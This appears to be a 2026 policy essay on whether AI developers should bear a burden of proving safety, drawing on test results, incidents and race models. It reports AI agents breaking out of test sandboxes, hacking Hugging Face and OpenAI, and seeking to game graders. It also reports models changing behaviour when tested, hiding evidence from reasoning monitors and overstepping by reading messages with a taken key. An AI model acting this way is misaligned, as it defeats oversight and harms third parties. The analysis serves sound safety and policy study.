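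Other evidence suggests a smaller effect, or one in the opposite direction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test. In November 2026 Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real Codex use. All six obeyed the warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

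How the models interpreted the test's purpose may explain the result. When a model correctly guessed that it should respect the warning, it did so 61.3 per cent of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, it respected the warning only 22.8 per cent of the time, perhaps because it mistook the warning for a malicious instruction. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could only approximately match the tests to real cases.

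Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. For a regulator, this is worse than a bias of known size, which it could correct for. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.2, for example, used readings from inside the model to judge whether awareness of a test had shaped the model's behaviour, and found a link to a specific choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts. But the company offered little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

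Testers can respond by making their tests more realistic. OpenAI's simulation of Codex tasks started from real conversations. When another model was asked to pick the real version of a task from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected for a perfect imitation. Astra showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of these simulations, far less often than in Apollo's tests but more than the 0.76 per cent in the original records. But tests based on ordinary work contain few opportunities for a disaster.

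### Reading the model's reasoning

If a model's behaviour in a test is unreliable evidence of its safety, testers can try to find out why it behaved as it did. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An engineer or another model can read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions.

OpenAI measures how much this reasoning reveals. One model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. For example, the testers may add a hint to a problem and ask the monitor whether the hint changed the answer. They compare the results when the monitor sees only the reasoning, only the actions, or both.

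Astra's reasoning was less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less and often left out evidence the monitor needed. The gap narrowed when both models wrote at length. A monitor given only the actions did somewhat better with Astra than with Sol, but a monitor given everything generally did worse with Astra.

In a separate test, OpenAI asked models to solve problems while following an instruction about how to write their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens (short pieces of text) long, Astra complied 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. As a model gains more control over its written reasoning, readers can place less trust in that reasoning as a record of how the model reached its answer.

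This weakens one of OpenAI's reassuring results. In the Codex simulation, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. But OpenAI judged misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought, so Astra may have received fewer flags partly because its reasoning revealed less. Tests that measured actions also point to a real improvement. When Astra met a barrier in a simulated workplace, it tried to get around it in 19 per cent of runs, compared with 64 per cent for Sol.

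OpenAI released Astra because it judged that the improvement in behaviour outweighed the loss of visibility. It also said that if visibility declined in the same way in later models, it would probably soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour. Its shorter *Safety overview* (2026) calls for auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

Other developers are seeing similar signs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 ranks the model among the best Anthropic has tested at controlling its written reasoning, and takes this and related results as "weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor". Design choices could make monitoring harder still. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which let a model repeat some of its internal calculations before writing anything. Several safety experts worried less about Astra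 than about rivals taking the idea further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI says it is quite confident that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning.

### Looking inside

Researchers can also use interpretability, which means examining the numbers inside a model while it works. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues found no case where this work had produced results that would meaningfully strengthen an argument for a model's safety.

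Researchers have since made progress. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, one team gave a model the hidden aim of getting high scores from the programs that graded its answers, even where their grading was wrong. Four other teams tried to discover the aim. The three that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed.

Interpretability also offers a partial remedy for evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that every model it examined internally distinguished tests from real use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting its internal activity, they got it to behave in the test as it did with real users. In the earlier example, a method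 like this could raise the catch rate from 20 per cent back towards 80.

But it is much easier to look for a pattern that researchers have described in advance than to show that a model contains nothing dangerous. The teams at Anthropic knew something was wrong with their model, and Hua and colleagues had created the behaviour they were looking for, so neither result shows that the model studied had no other faults.

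### The comparison with medicines

Doctors prescribe many drugs without knowing exactly how they work. The FDA approved lithium for mania in 1970, and researchers still disagree about why it helps. Surgeons used anaesthetics for more than a century without an accepted explanation of how they make people unconscious. If trials can justify selling a drug that nobody fully understands, perhaps tests can justify releasing an opaque model.

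Drug trials work partly because a pill can't recognise a trial, although patients can, and this affects the results because people who believe they are taking an effective medicine often report feeling better. Researchers therefore give some patients a dummy pill and tell no one who received which until the end. Realistic tests are similarly meant to keep AI models from recognising that they are being tested, but this blinding has in effect failed if a model mentions testing in half its samples.

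Patients in a drug trial roughly resemble the people who will later take the drug, and their livers and kidneys work in much the same way. The tasks people give an AI model have nothing comparable in common, and attackers look for requests the testers missed.

Drug trials miss rare harms too. About 2,500 patients took the diabetes drug troglitazone in trials before its approval in 1997, and none suffered liver failure. By the 3/n rule, that result ruled out only rates above roughly 1 in 830. Dozens of cases then appeared among the many people who took the drug after approval, and it left the American market in 2000. Regulators could correct the mistake because the harm came one patient at a time, but they might not get that chance with a model whose first serious failure was a catastrophe.

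The trials had also shown signs of liver strain in about 2 per cent of patients, and doctors knew enough about the liver to see this as a warning. Astra's 34 flags may be a similar warning. In one, the model took a password-like key from a running service and used it to read messages without asking. But nobody yet knows how well small oversteps like this predict large ones.

AI testers have some advantages over doctors. They can run the same model 20,000 times, restart it from any point, and provoke the worst behaviour they can think of without hurting a patient. Their tests may be more informative than a drug trial for narrow questions, such as whether a model can carry out a particular attack. But they are much less informative about whether a capable model will behave well in a situation nobody has simulated.

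The comparison with lithium defeats the claim that nobody should sell a product they don't understand. It does less to weaken the demand that developers show safety by testing, since lithium's makers had to do so, though opacity makes the task harder for both AI developers and the regulator. But the FDA asks for trials of well-understood drugs too. In 1938, Congress first required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe, after a liquid antibiotic killed about a hundred people. The cause was easy to understand. The manufacturer had dissolved the drug in a poison, and a simple test on animals would have revealed the danger.

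## Whether fast, mass deployment calls for review before release

Troglitazone harmed patients one at a time, whereas an AI company can change the model behind a chatbot for hundreds of millions of people in two days. Advocates therefore want a review before release. Opponents reply that the company can withdraw a faulty model just as quickly.

### How much harm comes before the correction

Let N be the number of people who use a model each week, r the number of serious harms per user per week, and T the number of weeks between the release of a fault and its withdrawal. The expected number of harms is

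N × r × T

Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users, and a new version seriously harms one user in a million each week, perhaps by encouraging someone with a mental illness to stop taking medicine. That makes 1,200 cases a week. If the developer withdraws the version after four days, about 690 people will have been harmed.

T includes the time the developer takes to notice the fault, decide what to do and withdraw the model. Noticing the fault can take the longest. Doctors might see nothing unusual in 1,200 cases scattered among 1.2 billion people, since some of those people would have stopped their medicine anyway. If nobody traced the cases to the chatbot for a year, there would be about 62,000.

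The value of a review therefore depends heavily on how fast the developer would otherwise correct the fault. Suppose one release in ten has a fault like this, and a review catches half of them. The review would prevent about 35 cases per release if the developer would otherwise take four days to correct the fault, and about 3,100 if it would take a year.

A large number of users isn't enough to justify a review, because it multiplies the benefits of a good release as well as the harms of a bad one. If a three-month review delays a version that gives better medical advice, 1.2 billion people go without that advice in the meantime.

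A company can also reduce the harm by releasing a model in stages. If it gave the faulty version to 1 per cent of its users, it would expect 12 cases in the first week. But a small stage can easily miss a rare fault. Among 10,000 users, this fault would cause about one case every two years, so a week's trial would have only a 1 per cent chance of producing one.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and tried it on a small group of users. OpenAI still missed that the update was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

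The company began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version and finished about 24 hours later, about five days after the release began.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. At the rate in the earlier example, about 360 serious harms would occur in five days. OpenAI's accounts give no estimate of the real number, which could be much higher or lower.

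Before the launch, the automated tests looked good and the trial users liked the new version. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because the trial users liked it. OpenAI now thinks the training may have gone wrong partly because it used people's thumbs-up ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. A trial that measured whether users liked the model could therefore favour them too.

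A regulator who had to prove danger would almost certainly have allowed the update. If OpenAI had carried the burden of proof, the lack of a sycophancy test could have counted against it, but only if the regulator had thought to ask for one. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over faults of this kind, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression. It also concluded that real use helps it find subtle problems that its tests miss.

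Reviewing every update would be slow. OpenAI made five major changes to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year, and reviewing them one after another, at three months each, would have taken fifteen months. A law that required approval for every change could also delay corrections, so it would need to let developers return to an earlier version without approval.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

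A company that can correct a fault quickly may still choose not to. According to Newswav, on 29 December 2025 the social network X offered its users a feature for altering photographs of real people with Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users asked Grok to undress women and children, and Grok's account posted the results publicly.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account in nine days, about fourteen times as many as in the previous nine. They conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of these images sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images over eleven days, using a broader definition that included swimwear.

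The group also estimated that about 23,000 of the images sexualised children. It based this on 101 such images in a random sample of 20,000, so sampling error alone could move the estimate by about a fifth in either direction. A separate analysis, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), found that 53 per cent of Grok's images showed people in minimal clothing.

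Fatimah (2026) reports in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* that a post from Grok's account had admitted "lapses in safeguards" by 3 January. X restricted the feature to paying users on 8 January and added technical limits on undressing people on 14 January, sixteen days after the launch. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives an average of 190 sexualised images a minute. At that rate, Grok would have produced about 1.4 million between 3 and 8 January. Conger and colleagues found that after the limits took effect on X, users could still make sexual images privately in Grok's app and on its website.

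xAI ran the software on its own computers and could have switched the feature off on the first day. But the people using the feature were getting what they wanted, and on 6 January X's head of product announced record engagement, though he did not mention the images. Journalists who asked about the problem at first received only the reply "legacy media lies", according to Associated Press' *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026). Many of the victims had never asked Grok for anything. Even a prompt withdrawal would not have deleted the copies that other people had saved.

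A review before release would probably have found this fault in an afternoon, because a tester needed only a photograph and a one-line request. Mann (2026) reports in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* that British law already required X to update its risk assessment before any significant change to its service. But X did not need anyone's approval to launch the feature. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January into whether X had met this and other duties. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on it in October.

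In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) asks whether Europe needs more AI regulation or better enforcement of the rules it has. In the Grok case, a regulator that could order an immediate suspension might have prevented most of the harm without reviewing the feature before release. But it would have acted only after the first victims had found their pictures online.

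### When a company can take a model back

Opponents of review before release have a strong case when a fault affects one conversation at a time and the company runs the model itself. OpenAI corrected its sycophantic update in five days. A three-month review that missed the sycophancy would have delayed the update without sparing users the fault. A model with a larger fault need not be much harder to withdraw, since Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026 when the government intervened.

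A legislature could require developers to release models in stages, watch for harm and keep the previous version ready to restore. The Grok case is a good reason to let a regulator order a model's withdrawal too. For ordinary faults in a chatbot, these measures might do more good than a long review before release.

They do much less for published weights, which the developer cannot recall, so T has no fixed end. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, notes in *Why we should regulate AI before development* that removing a model's safeguards with extra training can cost as little as $200. It also cites Meta's LLaMA model, which spread though Meta did not intend it to.

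Agents are also hard to correct in time, because they can take many actions without waiting for a person. A staged release reduces the number of agents but doesn't limit what a few of them can do in a weekend. OpenAI's agents, for example, had no public users when they attacked Hugging Face.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. It had switched off some safeguards to see the most the models could do. Each agent was supposed to work on an isolated virtual computer. Most of the agents that caused trouble ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

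According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the attack. Some tasks had no solution. While looking for ways to cheat, stuck agents got around the barriers, reached the internet and set up a shared message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

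The agents could already work out the answers to their tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, because they expected it to check whether they had obtained the answers honestly. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Some agents joined the attack even after writing in their reasoning that it was outside their task.

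OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through a flaw in shared software | An internal team saw some unauthorised activity at about this time |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the shared software | Staff investigated an alert and let the test continue |
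| 4–7 July | Overloaded the software until it failed | Closed the routes it knew about, then resumed testing |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and rebuilt the message board | Continued testing |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the break-in |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own systems | Investigated a new alert, linked the agents to Hugging Face and stopped the test |

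The agents ran programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also obtained passwords, other credentials and some internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the agents altered the company's public models or datasets. At OpenAI, the agents could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

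Hugging Face detected the attack on its own and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were involved until 20 July. Hugging Face noticed the attack first, even though OpenAI had far better access to the agents than anyone else.

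Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and could examine about 1,300 transcripts, but relied heavily on AI tools to read them. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential details, although the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They did not examine the events of May or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The public has only OpenAI's account of those, though a company has little reason to invent failures this embarrassing.

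Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during testing before release. METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, escaped tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from those incidents without knowing how many tests the companies ran.

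### Why a review before release would have come too late

A rule that applied only to public release would not have prevented the attack, and would never have applied to the research model that led it. The quarterly summaries of internal use that California requires might not have helped either, because the agents broke into Hugging Face less than seven weeks after they first reached the internet without permission.

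The models might have been safer after release than in the test. In an experiment after the attack, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. A developer could therefore have a sound safety case for its product and still run dangerous tests on the model inside it. If the weights were public, other people could also run the model without those protections. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

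Requiring more proof of safety could also cause more accidents of this kind. OpenAI was running ExploitGym partly to decide which safeguards its products needed, and a regulator who demanded better evidence would want more tests with the safeguards off. A sensible rule would make the developer show that its barriers were strong enough before it ran such tests. Showing this is a narrower task than proving that a model is safe, and outsiders can check the barriers by trying to break out of them. American laboratories must already register and meet containment rules before holding certain dangerous germs.

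But barriers may not be enough for long. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. A developer might also have to show that its agents would respect the limits of a task, which is much harder to test.

CFG wants safety guarantees even earlier, before development. That would help with models that nobody should build, but OpenAI could have offered only forecasts at that stage, which might well have missed this danger. When the company later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model, it found that agents had probed their barriers and contacted one another more often as training went on, and that the training had sometimes rewarded the probing. A developer would need to keep producing evidence during training to catch a change like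 that.

The alert of 27 June shows how a burden of proof could work inside a company. The staff on duty learned that agents were using a message board and moving through the network, and decided they did not have to stop the test. If the rule had been to stop until someone showed that the barriers were working, the attack two weeks later might not have happened. But OpenAI did interrupt the tests in early July, and resumed them before the people in charge understood what the message board meant. An outside reviewer relying on their account would probably have let the tests resume too.

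After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its training and tightened its controls. Stronger barriers around a test would not have protected the victims of the Grok feature, which became dangerous when X released it to the public. A law meant to prevent both kinds of harm would have to require evidence of safety before risky internal tests and again before release.

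## Whether voluntary promises can survive competition

OpenAI paused its training after the attack on Hugging Face, though no law required it to. If companies reliably showed such restraint, a legal duty to prove safety would add little. Advocates of that duty doubt that they will, because a company that waits may fall behind one that doesn't.

### Two companies and one choice

Suppose two companies are building similar models, and each can either test carefully or hurry. The numbers below measure how well each company does, counting its profits and its share of the harm from any disaster.

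| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A hurries** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Company A earns more by hurrying, whatever company B does. It earns 4 instead of 3 if B is careful, and 1 instead of 0 if B hurries. The same is true for B, so both companies hurry and earn 1, when both would have earned 3 by being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to be careful doesn't help, because each company gains by breaking it.

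If a law imposes a fine of 2 on any company that hurries, a company that hurries alone gets 2, which is less than the 3 it would get by being careful too. If both hurry, each gets −1, which is less than the 0 it would get by being careful while the other hurries. Both companies are therefore careful, and both are better off than without the fine, so a company that is hurrying now can sincerely want a law against it.

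In this example, any fine above 1 would be enough if the authorities caught every breach, but it would have to be above 2 if they caught only half. No fine deters a company outside the law's reach. If B is abroad and pays nothing, it hurries and gets 4, while A obeys the law and gets 0.

Opponents can dispute the payoffs. Zuckerberg thinks customers will avoid agents that ignore instructions, which would make hurrying less profitable. If the payoff for hurrying alone were only 2, a company would prefer to be careful as long as it expected its rival to be careful too, so a believable promise would be enough to keep both careful.

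Promises can also hold if the companies face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each company is careful until the other hurries, then hurries in every later round. A company that breaks its promise gains 1 now and loses 2 in each later round, so it does better to keep the promise if the chance of another round is always above one in three. This works only if each company can see what the other did and no single round can settle the whole contest. Many people who fear a catastrophe think one round might settle it.

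### A race that somebody wins for good

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest with a single winner. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team wins and its AI works, each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. When e is 1, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster.

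Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, and with μ and e both equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. But if e falls to one half, two teams take every precaution and the risk disappears. Competition therefore doesn't always destroy safety, even in a model that was built to study how it might.

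Knowing more about one another can make the teams less careful. If both teams in the example know how capable each of them is, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a leader with a rival close behind takes more risks to stay ahead. This result concerns knowledge of capabilities, whereas companies that want to hold each other to a promise need to know about each other's precautions.

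A law that made both teams take full precautions would remove the 50 per cent chance of disaster. The more capable team would still win, because both scores would fall by the same amount.

The model leaves out customers, courts and any second race, and it assumes that safety always slows a team down. In 2026 the leading developers were releasing new AI models within weeks of one another, and none had won permanently. The formula helps identify the conditions that make a race dangerous, but it is not useful for estimating how dangerous the real one is.

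### What companies did about their early promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight promises about safety, security and public trust from fifteen AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024 that each company had done what it said. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13.

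The details partly fit the advocates' theory. All sixteen companies described what their models could do, which also advertises them. But eleven scored zero on protecting their models' weights from theft, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every kind of risk listed in the promise.

Other results fit poorly with the view that competition is the main reason companies break promises. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent. If that view were right, the companies racing hardest should have done worst. The large developers also have more staff and attract more scrutiny, and some of the promises made little sense for companies that mostly use other people's models.

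The scores could be too low, because a company got no credit for anything it kept private, although only one of the eight promises was about publishing information. They could also be too high. For example, Meta got its point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents people from detecting abuse.

Unlike those promises, the ones that companies made around the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 committed them to holding back a dangerous model. Each company would decide what level of risk was intolerable, and agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't stay below that level, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The company would also judge whether it had stayed below that level. Bengio welcomed the promise but thought it would eventually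 need formal regulation behind it, Computer Weekly reported.

The companies had until a summit in France in early 2025 to publish their limits, according to the law firm Freshfields. That February, the watchdog group The Midas Project found that most of the sixteen original signatories had failed to meet some part of the promise. Its announcement, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025), named Meta, xAI and Mistral among those that fell short.

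By December 2025 there were twenty signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six that had published no safety framework and two, IBM and Samsung, that had published something narrower. The other twelve, including the leading American developers, had published one. The harder part of the promise is withholding a valuable model while a rival sells a similar one.

### Promises that depend on rivals

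Two of the leading developers address that problem in their policies. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

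The condition about overall risk is less strict than it sounds. If criminals can already use a rival's model to break into banks, a second model with the same ability may add little risk. OpenAI could therefore meet the condition most easily when the risk was already high.

From September 2023, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the commitment had never been unconditional. A footnote in the policy's second version let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent ones.

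Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer.

But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also gives reasons that have little to do with rivals. The company often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one of its thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also ambiguous. The old policy might also have required protection against the most capable state hackers,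 which the research organisation RAND considers "currently not possible". A law could remove the fear of rivals without solving either problem.

The claim that a careful developer makes the world less safe by stopping is also open to question. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, with μ and e equal to 1 and no team knowing anyone's capability, the chance of disaster falls from 67 to 50 per cent when one of three teams drops out, because the other two feel less pressure. The model assumes all the teams are alike, whereas Anthropic assumes it is more careful than the companies that would carry on. Anthropic may be right, but every company in the race can say the same about itself, and outsiders can't easily check.

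In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models powerful enough to automate the work of large research teams. If Anthropic had clear evidence that no rival would soon have such a model, it would wait until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. If it had strong evidence that every rival with such a model could make that argument, it would wait until its own safeguards were at least as good as theirs.

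In the first situation, Anthropic would put the burden of proof on itself. But it admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies, and when the evidence about rivals is unclear, the promise doesn't bind it. The promise also doesn't cover a close race against a careless rival, the situation in the two-company game. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing.

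Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later viewed it more positively. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place, and it began publishing regular reports on its overall level of risk. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to promise less without publishing more.

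The original policy had also done some good. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund count eleven companies that followed Anthropic. Lawmakers then used the frameworks as a basis for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European code of practice. So one company's unenforceable promise can lead to partly enforceable duties for many. But once a law makes a company follow its own framework, the company has a reason to promise less in it.

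Anthropic doesn't think voluntary policies are enough. Its current policy recommends that outside bodies decide which frontier developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. That is close to what Wasil and colleagues propose, and it goes further than Anthropic's draft bill, which leaves the government to prove danger in court.

### The pauses of 2026

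In August 2026 OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, and later said it had restarted that run on 28 August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that tighter security caused significant costs and delays, and that new monitoring increased the computing power needed for the monitored activity by about 20 per cent.

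OpenAI also now requires staff to pause a training run or test if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. In June, staff let the test continue after an alert. The new rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, and OpenAI adopted it although no statute required it.

On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its research environments and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

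Outsiders could not fully confirm that the problems were gone. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, The Straits Times reported on 23 October in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

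Anthropic said in August that it had also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, after finding that its models had broken into real organisations during tests.

Most of this restraint came after something had gone wrong. OpenAI's August pause followed the attack on Hugging Face, although the company was also responding to early evidence that Astra might reach the highest level of hacking ability in its framework. The September pause followed a near miss, an escape that OpenAI said it had contained. The two pauses lasted only about 25 days in total, so a rival three months behind would still have been about two months behind when they ended.

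The best evidence against the advocates is OpenAI's decision to shelve the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in late September that the company did so because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its tasks. OpenAI acted before the model had hurt any customer. But it had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra only that month, so it still had a leading model to sell. It was also under unusual scrutiny, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes as growing across the industry. One decision made in those conditions is weak evidence about what a company would do if it were about to lose its lead and nobody was watching.

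Amodei seems to share that doubt. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry should pace itself and made the same pledge on evaluators, while Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown.

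Evaluators could help promises last by showing companies when a rival has abandoned its precautions, so that they can respond. But evaluators couldn't fine a company that broke its promise. Rivals that agree to delay their products may also be breaking competition law, which exists to stop companies from agreeing to sell less. Even a voluntary agreement might therefore need a statute to permit it.

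### The White House accord

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord at the White House. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the work.

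The accord created no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and told reporters that the companies "understand that they have to self-police" (ABP Live, *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*). Its wording leaves open the possibility of parts of it becoming law.

Wang and colleagues had recommended that future promises be precise and publicly verifiable. *US AI accord*, by Kumari, points out that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method, so an auditor at one company might demand far more than an auditor at another. The outside check improves on the 2023 promises, which provided no way to monitor compliance. But none of the four measures requires a company to withhold a model that fails the check, which makes the accord weaker on that point than what several of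 the same companies had promised around the Seoul summit.

Further federal action may have to wait for a task force that Trump announced on 4 October. The task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

### If the race moves abroad

An American law could stop American companies from undercutting one another but still leave them exposed to foreign competitors. Opponents of such a law usually point to China. The three Chinese companies that made the Seoul promises had not published safety frameworks by November 2025, and Hugging Face turned to Chinese models to defend itself in July. If American models arrived late, more customers might turn to Chinese ones, and the most capable systems might eventually come from companies that American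 regulators could not inspect.

A law can bind some foreign companies, because a legislature can apply the same rule to anyone who sells in its market. An American law would cover a Chinese developer that wanted American customers, but not one that sold only elsewhere, and it would be hard to enforce against one that published its weights for anyone to download.

Foreign developers also face rules at home. Since 2023 China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register before they offer many kinds of chatbot to the public. Officials there pay close attention to political content, so a chatbot that passes may still be dangerous in the ways that Bengio and colleagues fear.

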